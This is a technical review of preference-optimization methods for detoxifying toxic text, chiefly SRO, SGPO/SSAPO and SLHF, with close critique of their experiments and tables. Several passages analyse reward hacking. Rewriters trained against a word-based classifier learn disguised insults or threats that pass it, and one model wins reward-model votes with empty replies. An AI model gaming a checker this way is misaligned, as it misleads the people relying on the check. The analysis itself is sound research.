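The right-hand side is the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, are based on this identity. The ½ doesn't change the result, because $\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples.

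At $\beta=0.01$, SRO is close to plain reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, plus a push against copying whenever a rewrite passes. This partly answers the objection that the update treats $a$ as a constant. SRO's gradient has no term for how a change in $\theta$ would change the screener's verdict, but sampling supplies that information, because the model tries different rewrites and training makes those that pass more likely. The argument depends on the model sampling at random from its current probabilities. If it always wrote its most likely rewrite, the identity would not hold. Xie and colleagues write $y$ as a sample but do not describe their sampling settings.

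On this reading, SRO also lacks the separate penalty for moving away from the reference model that GRPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback usually include as a safeguard. For any given pair, widening the gap between the rewrite and the copy always lowers the loss, so how far the model moves depends mostly on the learning rate ($2\times10^{-5}$) and on when training stops.

### No reward for keeping the meaning

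No part of the loss measures whether $y$ means the same as $x$. If the model rewrites "That's a stupid idea" as "That's a great idea", the screener should pass it, and training then makes that rewrite more likely, just as it would for "That's a bad idea". "Have a nice day" would also pass. The input is the only text in the loss that is certain to have the original meaning, and the pass branch lowers its probability.

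SRO preserves meaning by starting from a paraphrasing model, which already gives most of its probability to sentences that resemble the input. Training with a small learning rate mainly shifts probability among sentences the model was already likely to write. This can work well for a while, but nothing corrects the model if it starts to drift from the input's meaning.

Without changing the game or the loss, the screener could pass a rewrite only if it is non-toxic and its similarity to the input is above some threshold, as in *AMEND*. "Have a nice day" would then fail, and the fail branch would make the model less likely to produce it. A developer could check similarity with an existing sentence encoder, without any parallel data. "That's a great idea" might still pass, because sentences that differ in one word often have similar vectors even when their meanings are opposed.

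### Pass or fail, or a score

The fail branch exists because preference is incomplete, and part of that gap comes from discarding the score an SVM computes before it assigns a label. Suppose positive scores pass, "That's an idiotic idea" scores −0.3, and "That's an idiotic idea, you moron" scores −1.8. The screener labels both 0, which leaves them unranked, but the scores rank the first above the second.

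A developer could also train a second classifier on Jigsaw's label for severe toxicity and use it to rank ordinary insults above severe ones, without paying for new annotation. This would rank only some of the failures, because most pairs of insults would still fall in the same class.

Another part of the problem comes from drawing only one rewrite per input. With several, some may pass while others fail, which gives an ordinary preference pair. If each rewrite passes independently with probability $p$, then $k$ rewrites include at least one of each kind with probability

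$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

For a weak rewriter with $p=0.2$, this rises from 32% with two rewrites to 59% with four and 83% with eight. Sampling several outputs and comparing them is common. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* notes that Qwen2's developers used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses for each DPO pair.

There are still good reasons to prefer a plain pass or fail. The SVM's scores are uncalibrated, so a comment twice as far from the boundary needn't be twice as toxic, or more toxic at all. The SVM was never trained to compare two toxic comments. Once a toxic comment is beyond the margin, its hinge loss is zero, and training does nothing further to make its score reflect how toxic it is. A long comment with several mild swear words could easily be scored as more toxic than a short threat.

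Ranking failures by small differences in an unreliable score could do more harm than leaving them unranked. In the translation experiments of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, made the translations worse. In the summarisation experiments, removing the closest pair for each input, about 15% of the data, improved the results. These findings count against ranking every pair of failures, but they don't rule out using pairs whose scores differ widely.

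Standard DPO would also ignore some of the information in the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one response is better, but not how much better it is. If a developer turns scores into winners and losers, DPO treats a gap of 1.5 the same as a gap of 0.01. To use the size of the gap, the developer needs a different loss or a reinforcement learning method such as GRPO.

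Binary feedback is also simpler. SRO needs one rewrite and one verdict per step, and it would work with a human moderator or an outside service that returns only "accept" or "reject". It can also learn from inputs on which every rewrite fails. With pass-or-fail rewards and four rewrites per input, each passing with probability $p=0.2$, all four would fail on 41% of inputs. The model would learn nothing from those inputs under GRPO, which compares the rewrites with each other, while SRO would still lower the probability of all four.

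## What the screener experiments show, and how far they can be trusted

Xie and colleagues tested SRO in October 2024 with one starting model, one screener and one language. They trained the T5 paraphraser on Jigsaw's toxic sentences for 15 epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 16. If they used all 14,000 sentences, training involved about 13,000 weight updates and 210,000 rewrites.

The screener, an SVM, worked from TF-IDF scores, which give a word more weight the more often it appears in a text and the fewer other texts contain it. Xie and colleagues trained it on 95% of the Jigsaw data, and it labelled 98.6% of the remaining 5% correctly. Labelling every sentence "non-toxic" would have scored about 90%. The held-out part contains about 6,700 sentences, so the SVM made about 94 mistakes. If the held-out part has the same mix as the whole, about 700 of its sentences are toxic,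 and the SVM caught about 87% of those even if every mistake was a missed toxic sentence.

This accuracy looks a little too high. The F1 score, a common measure for unbalanced data, is the harmonic mean of the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches and the share of its toxic labels that are correct. Ninety-four mistakes would give an F1 of about 0.93, whichever sentences the SVM got wrong. Logacheva and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a large neural network, on a million Jigsaw sentences and reached only 0.76 on Jigsaw's test set. A classifier that only weighs words is unlikely to beat RoBERTa by so much, so the SVM probably had an easier test. Xie and colleagues also do not report how often the SVM misclassifies T5's rewrites, which is the error rate that matters during training.

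### How SRO scored

The table compares SRO with some of the systems that Logacheva and colleagues tested in 2022. The last column gives the share of 200 sentences that human judges found civil, faithful and fluent all at once, a figure nobody has published for SRO.

| | STA | SIM | FL | J | J from human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.66 | – |
| Human rewrites | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 | – |
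| CondBERT | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Deleting swear words | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| BART, all ParaDetox pairs | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| BART, 1,000 ParaDetox pairs | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.62 | – |
| BART, 1,393 pairs from a paraphrase collection | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

SRO's J equals that of the human rewrites, which Xie and colleagues describe as matching human performance. But a model can score higher than the human rewrites on J, as BART does. People change more of the sentence than a cautious model does, which lowers their SIM.

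SRO gets its score by preserving meaning and writing fluently, but it is weaker at removing toxicity. The test classifier still labels about 14% of its rewrites toxic, compared with 1% or 2% for ParaGeDi and CondBERT. A website that wants to publish rewritten comments without further checks might therefore prefer the older systems, despite their lower J.

Xie and colleagues print rewrites for only three examples, which they chose themselves. The rewrites are mostly sensible. SRO turns "this whole article is bullshit" into "This whole article is not that good", while Mask&Infill's rewrite describes the article as "compelling". In another example, SRO softens the end of the sentence but misspells "zoological".

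The scores for the human rewrites and all ten rival systems exactly match those in Logacheva and colleagues' table, so Xie and colleagues probably copied them. Researchers often do this, and it is harmless if the new system is tested on the same sentences and scored the same way. However, Xie and colleagues do not say which sentences they tested SRO on. About a quarter of the sentences in ParaDetox come from Jigsaw, so if the test used the 671 ParaDetox test sentences, SRO may have been trained on some of them, though without their human rewrites.

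### Two ways of calculating J

The scoring does seem to differ between SRO's rows and the copied ones. Multiplying SRO's three averages gives 0.86 × 0.84 × 0.92 = 0.665. Truncated to two decimals, this product matches the printed J for SRO, and the same calculation matches the printed J for all ten SRO variants that Xie and colleagues tested. It does not match for all the copied rows. For example, DLSM's printed J is 0.25, but its product is 0.30.

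The likely reason is that the older scores average each sentence's product. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021) define J this way in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, and several of them later worked on ParaDetox. SRO's J might be slightly lower if calculated this way. For the five BART models in Logacheva and colleagues' table, which also rewrite whole sentences, the printed J is between 0 and 0.02 below the product of the averages. A similar difference would put SRO's J between 0.64 and 0.66, and its lead over CondBERT and ParaGeDi between 0.02 and 0.04.

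A lead of that size is uncertain. On 671 test sentences, a J of 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.013, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.019 if their errors are independent. A gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, and a gap of 0.04 is borderline. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test sentences. Retraining the model with a different random seed would add more variation.

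### Stronger systems that the comparison leaves out

Xie and colleagues left out the BART models that Logacheva and colleagues trained on parallel data, which makes sense because SRO is a method for developers who have no such data. But the strongest of those models scored 0.68, in the same table as the scores Xie and colleagues copied. Their claim to outperform other models therefore holds only among systems trained without parallel data.

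The omitted rows also show how much annotation SRO saves. BART scored 0.62 with 1,000 pairs, 0.65 with one rewrite for each training sentence and 0.68 with all the rewrites. SRO scored 0.66, between the last two. At ParaDetox's prices, 1,000 pairs cost about $70 and the whole dataset $812, so on this benchmark SRO replaces at most a few hundred dollars' worth of crowd work. It would save more in a language where crowd workers are hard to find, but nobody seems to have tested it in one.

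SRO's automatic J of 0.66 gives little indication of what people would think of its rewrites. CondBERT and ParaGeDi tie on automatic J, yet judges accepted 15% of CondBERT's rewrites and 37% of ParaGeDi's. BART trained on pairs from an existing paraphrase collection scores below both on automatic J, yet judges preferred it to both by a wide margin. SRO's three scores resemble those of BART trained on ParaDetox more than those of the older systems, which is mildly encouraging. But deleting swear words has an even higher SIM, 0.93, and judges thought it preserved the meaning only 44.5% of the time.

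By October 2024 a developer could also do better without training a model. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024), published that April, reports that GPT-3.5 reached a J of 0.70 on the ParaDetox test set with only an instruction to replace the offensive words, and 0.77 with ten example pairs in the prompt, chosen separately for each input. Three annotators compared these rewrites with BART's and preferred GPT-3.5's 76% of the time for civility, 81% for meaning and 84% for fluency. Only the higher score depends on parallel data, because the example pairs came from the full ParaDetox training set. SRO still offered a rewriter that a developer could run without paying for a commercial model.

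### Removing parts of the loss

The most useful missing comparison is with the T5 paraphraser before SRO training. Without its score on the same test, we cannot tell how much of the 0.66 comes from SRO and how much from the paraphraser. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* reports scores for a T5 paraphraser with no detoxification training. These are only a rough substitute, because it may not be the same T5 and the test set was different and harder. The table lists them with the two reduced versions of SRO that Xie and colleagues trained.

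| | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 paraphraser, different test set | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| SRO without the copying penalty | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| SRO without failed rewrites | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Full SRO | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

If Xie and colleagues' T5 started with an STA near 0.15, SRO made a large difference. A plain paraphraser usually keeps the insult because it is part of the sentence's meaning. Raising STA from there to 0.86 while keeping SIM at 0.84 would be the best evidence that the method works.

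When Xie and colleagues discarded the failed rewrites and trained only on those that passed, J fell from 0.66 to 0.51. They conclude that learning from failures contributes to the result. This is a reasonable reading, but the drop could have a duller cause. At the small $\beta$ they used, passes and failures get nearly equal and opposite pushes, and if the model samples at random, the two have the same average effect:

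$$\mathbb{E}\big[a\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-a)\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta P(a=1\mid x)$$

Discarding failures therefore halves the average push towards passing without changing its direction. The reduced version might just have learned more slowly. If so, training it for longer or with a higher learning rate would close much of the gap, but Xie and colleagues do not report trying either. Without random sampling, the failures could provide information that the passes do not.

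Removing the copying penalty did far more damage. Training still makes a passing rewrite more likely, but no longer compares it with the toxic input. J fell to 0.20, and two thirds of the outputs were still toxic. The outputs also drifted from the originals, with a SIM of 0.67.

A likely reason is that without the toxic input, nothing cancels the words it shares with the rewrite, though Xie and colleagues do not test this. Each pass raises the probability of all the harmless words in the rewrite and each failure lowers it, so the model gets much noisier information about the one word that matters.

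Xie and colleagues call the pass branch much more important than the fail branch. A developer could build the pass branch's pairs and train on them with ordinary DPO, without SRO, and this accounts for a J of 0.51. The method's new part, its use of failures, adds at most the remaining 0.15.

### Errors in the screener's verdicts

Xie and colleagues also trained SRO with a deliberately unreliable screener. For 10%, 20%, 50% or 70% of its verdicts, the screener ignored the rewrite and gave a fixed answer, which was always a pass in one set of runs and always a fail in another.

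| Verdicts overridden | STA, forced passes | SIM, forced passes | J, forced passes | STA, forced fails | SIM, forced fails | J, forced fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

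Overriding a tenth of the screener's verdicts worsens the result by 0.28 with forced passes and 0.36 with forced fails. Raising the share to 70% worsens it by only another 0.12 and 0.10. In the 10% forced-pass test, fewer than a tenth of the verdicts were wrong, since some of the rewrites forced to pass would have passed anyway. Xie and colleagues conclude that SRO is highly sensitive to its screener, and suggest that misleading pairs slow training because mistakes take extra effort to undo.

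This pattern is hard to explain. If the screener passes a rewrite without looking with probability $r$, and otherwise judges it as before, the chance of a pass becomes $r+(1-r)P$, where $P$ is the chance with a normal screener. With forced fails it becomes $(1-r)P$. The gradient is the same in both cases:

$$(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta P$$

Random errors therefore weaken the push towards passing without changing its average direction. With 10% errors it keeps 90% of its strength, and with 70% it keeps 30%. The experiments showed a large loss at first and a small one later, the reverse of what these figures suggest. The calculation leaves out the copying penalty, which applies more often with forced passes and less often with forced fails, but this effect also changes in proportion to $r$.

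Forced passes might do damage by teaching the model to prefer toxic rewrites, which would roughly explain the shape of the results. Suppose that only 15% of the model's early rewrites deserve to pass. With 10% forced passes, another 8.5% pass wrongly, so 36% of the rewrites that the model learns to prefer are toxic. At 20%, 50% and 70% forced passes, the share is 53%, 74% and 80%, rising steeply and then levelling off, as the damage does. But at the 10% level, for each toxic rewrite that wrongly passes, nine others fail and become less likely, which should more than compensate. The explanation also does not work for forced fails, which would wrongly reject only 1.5% of rewrites early in training and yet did more harm.

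Chance also seems unlikely to explain the drop of more than 0.3 in STA between the clean run and the first noisy ones, although Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs. Among the noisy runs, STA falls with each increase in noise in both sets. If the level of noise made no difference, four scores would fall in that order only one time in 24, and both sets would do so one time in 576. Differences between runs therefore seem to be much smaller than the drop. The clean run may have differed from the others in some further way, such as more careful tuning or a better choice of when to stop, but this is a guess. Repeating the clean run with several random seeds and adding runs with 1%, 2% and 5% of the verdicts overridden would be a simple test.

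Forced fails hurt more than forced passes at every level, which fits the results from removing parts of the loss. Each forced fail on a civil rewrite removes a comparison between that rewrite and the toxic input. With 70% forced fails, SRO's scores are almost the same as when the copying penalty is removed.

Random errors also don't represent real screener failures well. They may affect a rewrite in one epoch but not another, so they partly average out over 15 epochs. A real classifier that misses a certain kind of insult misses it every time, and a rewriter can learn to exploit that.

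### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Dan and colleagues' 2026 survey describes several kinds of error that matter for a screener. Classifiers miss implicit toxicity, such as sarcasm, condescension and slights against a group, because the offence is not in any particular word. Supervised classifiers also tend to fail when the writer rephrases or disguises an insult. Classifiers also flag dialect, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and other language that a community considers harmless. Some of these errors come from the labels, because annotators' backgrounds influence what they find toxic and many datasets reduce their disagreement to a single label.

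An SVM that uses TF-IDF scores is especially prone to these errors because it classifies text by adding up word weights. Rewriters can produce text that gets past it without being trained to. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022), which tests another rewriting method, includes this output from ParaGeDi: "Because nobody has time to pick up all the cotton." The sentence contains no rude word, so a screener that only weighs words would probably pass it, but it can still be a racist taunt, depending on who it is aimed at.

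Under SRO, the model learns from both kinds of screener error. If the screener misses condescension, condescending rewrites pass and the model becomes more likely to produce them. If the screener has learned to associate the word "gay" with toxic comments, a civil rewrite of "As a gay man, I think this article is crap" may fail because it keeps the word, which would teach the model to leave it out. The resulting rewrite would look clean but omit a fact about the writer. Dan and colleagues list the suppression of dialect and identity language among the unsolved problems of detoxification in general.

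Human rewrites sometimes have the second problem too. Logacheva and colleagues found that some ParaDetox workers replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, apparently because they considered any sensitive topic unacceptable.

A better screener would help with some of this. Language models recognise a wider range of toxic text than older classifiers do, but according to Dan and colleagues, these models are badly calibrated and can misjudge what is offensive in other cultures.

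### Optimising against a fixed classifier

Even a rare screener error can become common once a model trains against the screener. Suppose a paraphraser rewrites a sentence as an open insult with probability 0.80, a disguised insult with probability 0.15 and a civil version with probability 0.05. The screener rejects the open insult and passes the other two. If training eliminates the open insult and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, the model will write the disguised insult 75% of the time and the civil version 25% of the time. The pass rate rises from 20% to 100%, but the share of civil rewrites rises only from 5% to 25%.

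The disguised insult starts out more likely in this example because it is closer in meaning to the original, and a paraphraser tends to produce close rewrites. SRO relies on that tendency to preserve meaning, but the same tendency favours the smallest change that gets past the screener.

Something similar happens when a system only selects outputs by their score. Pesaranghader and colleagues ran sixteen prompts on each ParaDetox sentence and kept the rewrite with the highest J. The average J rose from 0.77 for the best single prompt to 0.89, while the human rewrites score 0.66. They did not have annotators judge the selected rewrites, and one of their examples suggests that the gain may be partly illusory. The input is a threat that ends "i will come to your house, and i will cut you." A rewrite with "harm" instead of "cut" scored 0, presumably because the classifier recognised it as toxic.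 A rewrite with "confront" still threatens to come to someone's house, but it scored 0.95 and was selected over a milder version that mentions only "consequences".

The same divergence can occur during training. It did when Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the classifier in their GRPO reward too much weight, and when one of the judges in AdvGame (2026) gave higher rewards to a less safe defender. In both cases the researchers noticed only because they also evaluated the result with another measure.

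Xie and colleagues partly took this precaution. They trained against the SVM and measured STA with a RoBERTa classifier, so an error peculiar to the SVM should show up as a lower STA. But both classifiers learned from Jigsaw labels, so they will share any mistake that comes from those labels. Xie and colleagues report only the RoBERTa figure, and it would also help to know how many of SRO's final rewrites pass the SVM. If 99% do, the gap between that and the STA of 86% would indicate that the model had learned to exploit the screener. A pass rate near 86% would suggest that it had not and simply needed more training.

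### Replications

No independent replication of SRO seems to have appeared by October 2026. Yuan and colleagues' June 2025 comparison of detoxification systems on hate speech included four systems from Xie and colleagues' table (Mask&Infill, DLSM, CondBERT and ParaGeDi), but not SRO.

A replication would be fairly easy. Xie and colleagues released their code and models, and Dale and colleagues published a scoring script that takes a file of toxic sentences and a file of rewrites. Running SRO and the untrained T5 through that script on the ParaDetox test sentences would put both on the same scale as the older systems.

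## Games that make a few preference labels go further

SRO avoids preference pairs by learning from a screener's pass-or-fail judgments. Three recent Stackelberg methods keep the pairs but aim to collect fewer of them or get more out of those available. In the first, a model labels most of its own training pairs. In the second, a model learns to improve on a first answer. The third searches for comparisons worth labelling. Their developers tested them on general chat and instruction-following rather than on toxicity, so we can only infer their value for detoxification.

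### Training against the worst plausible data

Stackelberg game preference optimization (SGPO), the method in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (published at NeurIPS 2025), treats the language model as the leader. The follower is an imaginary opponent that corrupts the preference data. For each preference pair, let the gap $\xi=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\xi)$, which is small when the gap is large and positive. The follower shifts the gaps to make the average loss as high as possible, and the leader looks for the model with the lowest loss after the shift:

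$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{\alpha:\,W_1(\alpha,\hat\alpha_\theta)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}\big[-\log\sigma(\xi)\big]$$

Here $\hat\alpha_\theta$ is the observed distribution of gaps under the model, $\alpha$ is the follower's altered version, and $\epsilon$ limits the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between them. If each distribution is pictured as piles of sand along a number line, $W_1$ is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the share of sand moved times how far it travels. With 100 pairs, each pair accounts for 1% of the sand, so lowering one gap by 1 gives a distance of 0.01, as does lowering all 100 gaps by 0.01.

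Suppose a simpler follower can change only how much each pair counts, and three pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, an average of 0.63. If the follower moves a tenth of the total weight from the easiest pair to the hardest, the weighted average rises to 0.73, and the hardest pair has more influence on how the model is updated.

SGPO's follower can raise the average loss more because it moves the gaps themselves. The three losses correspond to gaps of about 1.51, 0.43 and −0.84, so moving a tenth of the weight from the first to the last is a shift of 0.1 × 2.35, or about 0.24, measured as weight times distance. With a shift of the same size, the follower could bring the average loss close to 0.87 by moving a tiny share of the weight to a very negative gap.

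Extra weight on hard pairs can also backfire. The hardest pair in the example has a negative gap, so the model ranks the response labelled as worse above the other. The model may be wrong about this pair, but if the label is wrong, the extra weight pushes the model harder towards the mistake.

### The regret bound also covers DPO

A model's regret is how much worse it does on the true preferences than the best available model would. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* bounds SGPO's regret by $2\epsilon$ when the true gaps lie within $\epsilon$ of the observed ones. The loss never has a slope steeper than 1, so moving the gaps by $\epsilon$ changes the average loss by at most $\epsilon$. The chosen model's true loss is therefore at most $\epsilon$ above its observed loss, and a rival's true loss is at most $\epsilon$ below its observed loss. Since no rival had a lower observed loss than the chosen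 model, none can have a true loss more than $2\epsilon$ lower.

For DPO, the paper instead gives a lower bound on regret, which is $\delta-2\epsilon$ if the true gaps lie at a distance $\delta$ from those of the DPO model. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, DPO's regret would be at least 0.08, four times SGPO's maximum of 0.02. The proof also assumes that the best model for the worst-case data has nearly the same gaps as the DPO model.

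This contrast disappears in the basic version of the game. When gaps can take any value, the paper's own formula for the worst case is

$$\sup_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}\big[-\log\sigma(\xi)\big]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\sigma(\xi_i)+\epsilon$$

The sum is the ordinary DPO loss on the $N$ pairs, and $\epsilon$ is the same for every model. Adding a constant doesn't change which model is best, so SGPO and DPO choose the same model and have the same regret. The argument for the $2\epsilon$ bound requires only that the chosen model have the lowest observed loss, which is also true of the model DPO chooses.

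SGPO can therefore differ from DPO only if something restricts the follower. The practical version restricts it by keeping the gaps within a fixed window. The window also ensures that the follower has a best response, which a Stackelberg equilibrium requires. Without the window, the follower could always do slightly better by moving a smaller share of the weight further.

The bound also covers only small labelling errors. Reversing a label changes the sign of the gap, so a pair with a gap of 0.5 moves by 1, from 0.5 to -0.5. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the paper's recommended default, the follower can reverse only 1% of such pairs.

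### A model that labels its own answers

The practical version is called Stackelberg self-annotated preference optimization (SSAPO). It runs as follows:

1. The developer trains the model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs.
2. The model writes two responses to each of a new set of prompts. The response with the higher implied reward becomes the preferred one.
3. A solver finds the worst-case gaps, working on groups of 100 pairs and replacing the curved loss with a few straight lines.
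4. The developer updates the model on the pairs, taking the worst case into account, and returns to step 2 with more prompts.

In the main experiment, the three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. The prompts and the 2,000 labeled seed pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, so the experiment used about one thirtieth of the usual number of labels. The paper describes them as human labels, but UltraFeedback consists of AI feedback. Omitting the other 58,000 labels would save between $21,000 and $39,000 at the 36 to 67 cents researchers have reported for a human comparison, or about $3,500 at six cents for a GPT-4 label.

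When a model labels its own training pairs, it adds no outside information about what people prefer. It picks the response with the higher implied reward, and training then tends to widen the gap between the two rewards, whether the label is right or wrong. If a rewriting model gave slightly higher implied rewards to condescending rewrites than to plain ones, it would label the condescending ones as better, and training would strengthen that bias. A screener also misses some problems, but its judgments can differ from those of the model it screens.

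The worst-case step is meant to limit this kind of drift, but its effect is unclear from the published algorithm. In the pseudocode, each pair's weight is a sum that the solver's constraints force to equal 1, so the update is plain DPO on self-labelled pairs. The text also describes weighting the terms separately and optionally pulling each gap towards its worst-case value, and the experiments presumably used one of these.

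### Results from 2,000 labels

The table compares SSAPO with other ways of using the same 2,000 pairs, and with Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B trained on all the labels. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of 805 instructions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10. Spread Preference Annotation (SPA) is an earlier self-labelling method without a worst-case step.

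| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| Mistral-7B, SPA | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |
| Mistral-7B, SSAPO | 24.44 | 35.82 | 6.68 |
| Zephyr, all labels | 11.75 | 10.03 | 6.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 20.61 | 18.04 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, SPA | 21.85 | 24.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, SSAPO | 33.33 | 40.12 | 8.03 |

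Mistral trained with SSAPO uses a thirtieth as many labels as Zephyr and scores about twice as high on AlpacaEval 2. But its MT-Bench score is slightly lower than that of plain DPO on the 2,000 pairs.

Most of the gain seems to come from self-annotation rather than from the game. With $\epsilon$ set to 0, which removes the follower, the length-controlled score was 19.76, about 11 points above DPO on the seed pairs. The worst-case step adds about 5 more points.

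Even those 5 points are uncertain, because SSAPO's scores vary a lot between tests. Approximating the loss with seven lines instead of six lowered the score from 23.20 to 19.05, although seven lines should describe the worst case more accurately. The paper attributes the drop to an unstable solver. In a test of group sizes, the default size of 100 scored only 13.70, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so far below the main result.

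The test with wrong labels is also hard to interpret. When the team reversed a quarter of the seed labels, Mistral's length-controlled score fell from 26.90 to 19.70 and its raw score from 31.93 to 18.51, but Llama's length-controlled score rose from 33.33 to 43.74. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* suggests that the noise kept Llama from overfitting to the seed pairs. But the ten-point gain could also mean that the seed labels hardly matter for Llama, or that results vary this much from run to run. The test also doesn't check the regret bound, because with $\epsilon$ at 0.01 the follower could reverse a quarter of the pairs only if the average gap in those pairs were no more than 0.02.

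The paper comes close to toxicity only in one sample prompt, which asks whether "You acted really crazy last night" is offensive. The SPA model answers yes, while the SSAPO model answers that it depends on tone and context. One hand-picked example can't establish how well either model handles toxicity, and the SSAPO answer would be little use to a moderator who needs a yes or no.

### One model answers and another improves the answer

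*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (ICLR 2026), or SLHF, has a language model on both sides. The leader $\pi$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The follower $\omega$ reads both and writes an answer $y'$ that people should prefer to $y$. If $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers the leader's answer, the game without its KL penalties is

$$\max_\pi\min_\omega\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

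The leader therefore looks for an answer that is hard to improve on. In practice, a single network plays both roles and gets an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it plays the follower. The leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees its actual answer, whereas the user in the screening example knew only how often the developer screened.

Moving in sequence helps when preferences form a cycle. This can happen in detoxification because people may weigh civility, meaning and fluency differently. Suppose that three rewrites of a sentence have these scores:

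| Rewrite | Civility | Meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that 40% of annotators judge only by civility, 35% only by meaning and 25% only by fluency. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so no rewrite beats both of the others.

The Bradley-Terry model behind DPO cannot represent this cycle, since A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. The rewrite that gets the highest reward therefore depends on which comparisons the developer collected. It is A if they compared only A with B and B with C, but B if they compared only B with C and C with A. Multiplying the three scores, as J does, avoids the cycle and puts C first, even though three quarters of the annotators prefer B to C.

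Rewrite A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. If two models choose rewrites at the same time, each trying to be preferred, the Nash equilibrium is to pick A half the time, B a fifth of the time and C the rest. The SLHF leader always picks A, because A loses to its strongest rival by less than B or C does. The follower then responds with C.

The follower also helps a user who rejects the first answer. Suppose the three groups of annotators are equally large, and a user from one of them likes A best. Drawing rewrites independently from the Nash equilibrium produces A within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70%. If the leader starts at random and the follower improves on each rewrite in turn, the figures are 67% and 100%. The gain in this small example comes only from not repeating a rewrite, so drawing at random without repeats would do equally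 well.

### What the second answer gains

To test SLHF on preferences that can form cycles, the team used HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people rated on five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. They trained one reward model per quality and gave each an equal vote. For 57% of prompts, the votes on 20 answers contained at least one cycle. Some of these cycles probably come from the models' mistakes, since they agreed with held-out human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time.

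With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, the leader's answers won 73% of the votes against the original model's, about the same share as answers from a model trained towards a Nash equilibrium. The follower's answers won 80% against the original model's and 60.5% against the leader's. The follower needed training to do this, since the original model's attempts to improve the leader's answers won only 36% of the votes.

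The votes came from the same reward models that guided training, so a high score can reflect their mistakes. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the setting with the best leader won about 85% of the votes by answering every prompt with a short, empty request for more information.

A larger experiment used outside benchmarks. The team started from Tulu 3, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge during training. The DPO model in the table also started from Tulu 3 but was trained on answers and feedback from frontier models. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

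| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.83 | 14.26 | 67.46 |
| DPO | 33.37 | 40.15 | 75.23 |
| SLHF, leader's answer | 35.04 | 25.59 | 71.71 |
| SLHF, follower's answer | 44.57 | 34.47 | 61.92 |

SLHF beats DPO only after correcting for length. The follower is also worse than the starting model at following exact instructions, perhaps because its prompt is longer. A rewriter must also follow an exact instruction, to keep the meaning, so a detoxification test should check whether the second rewrite changes the original meaning more than the first does.

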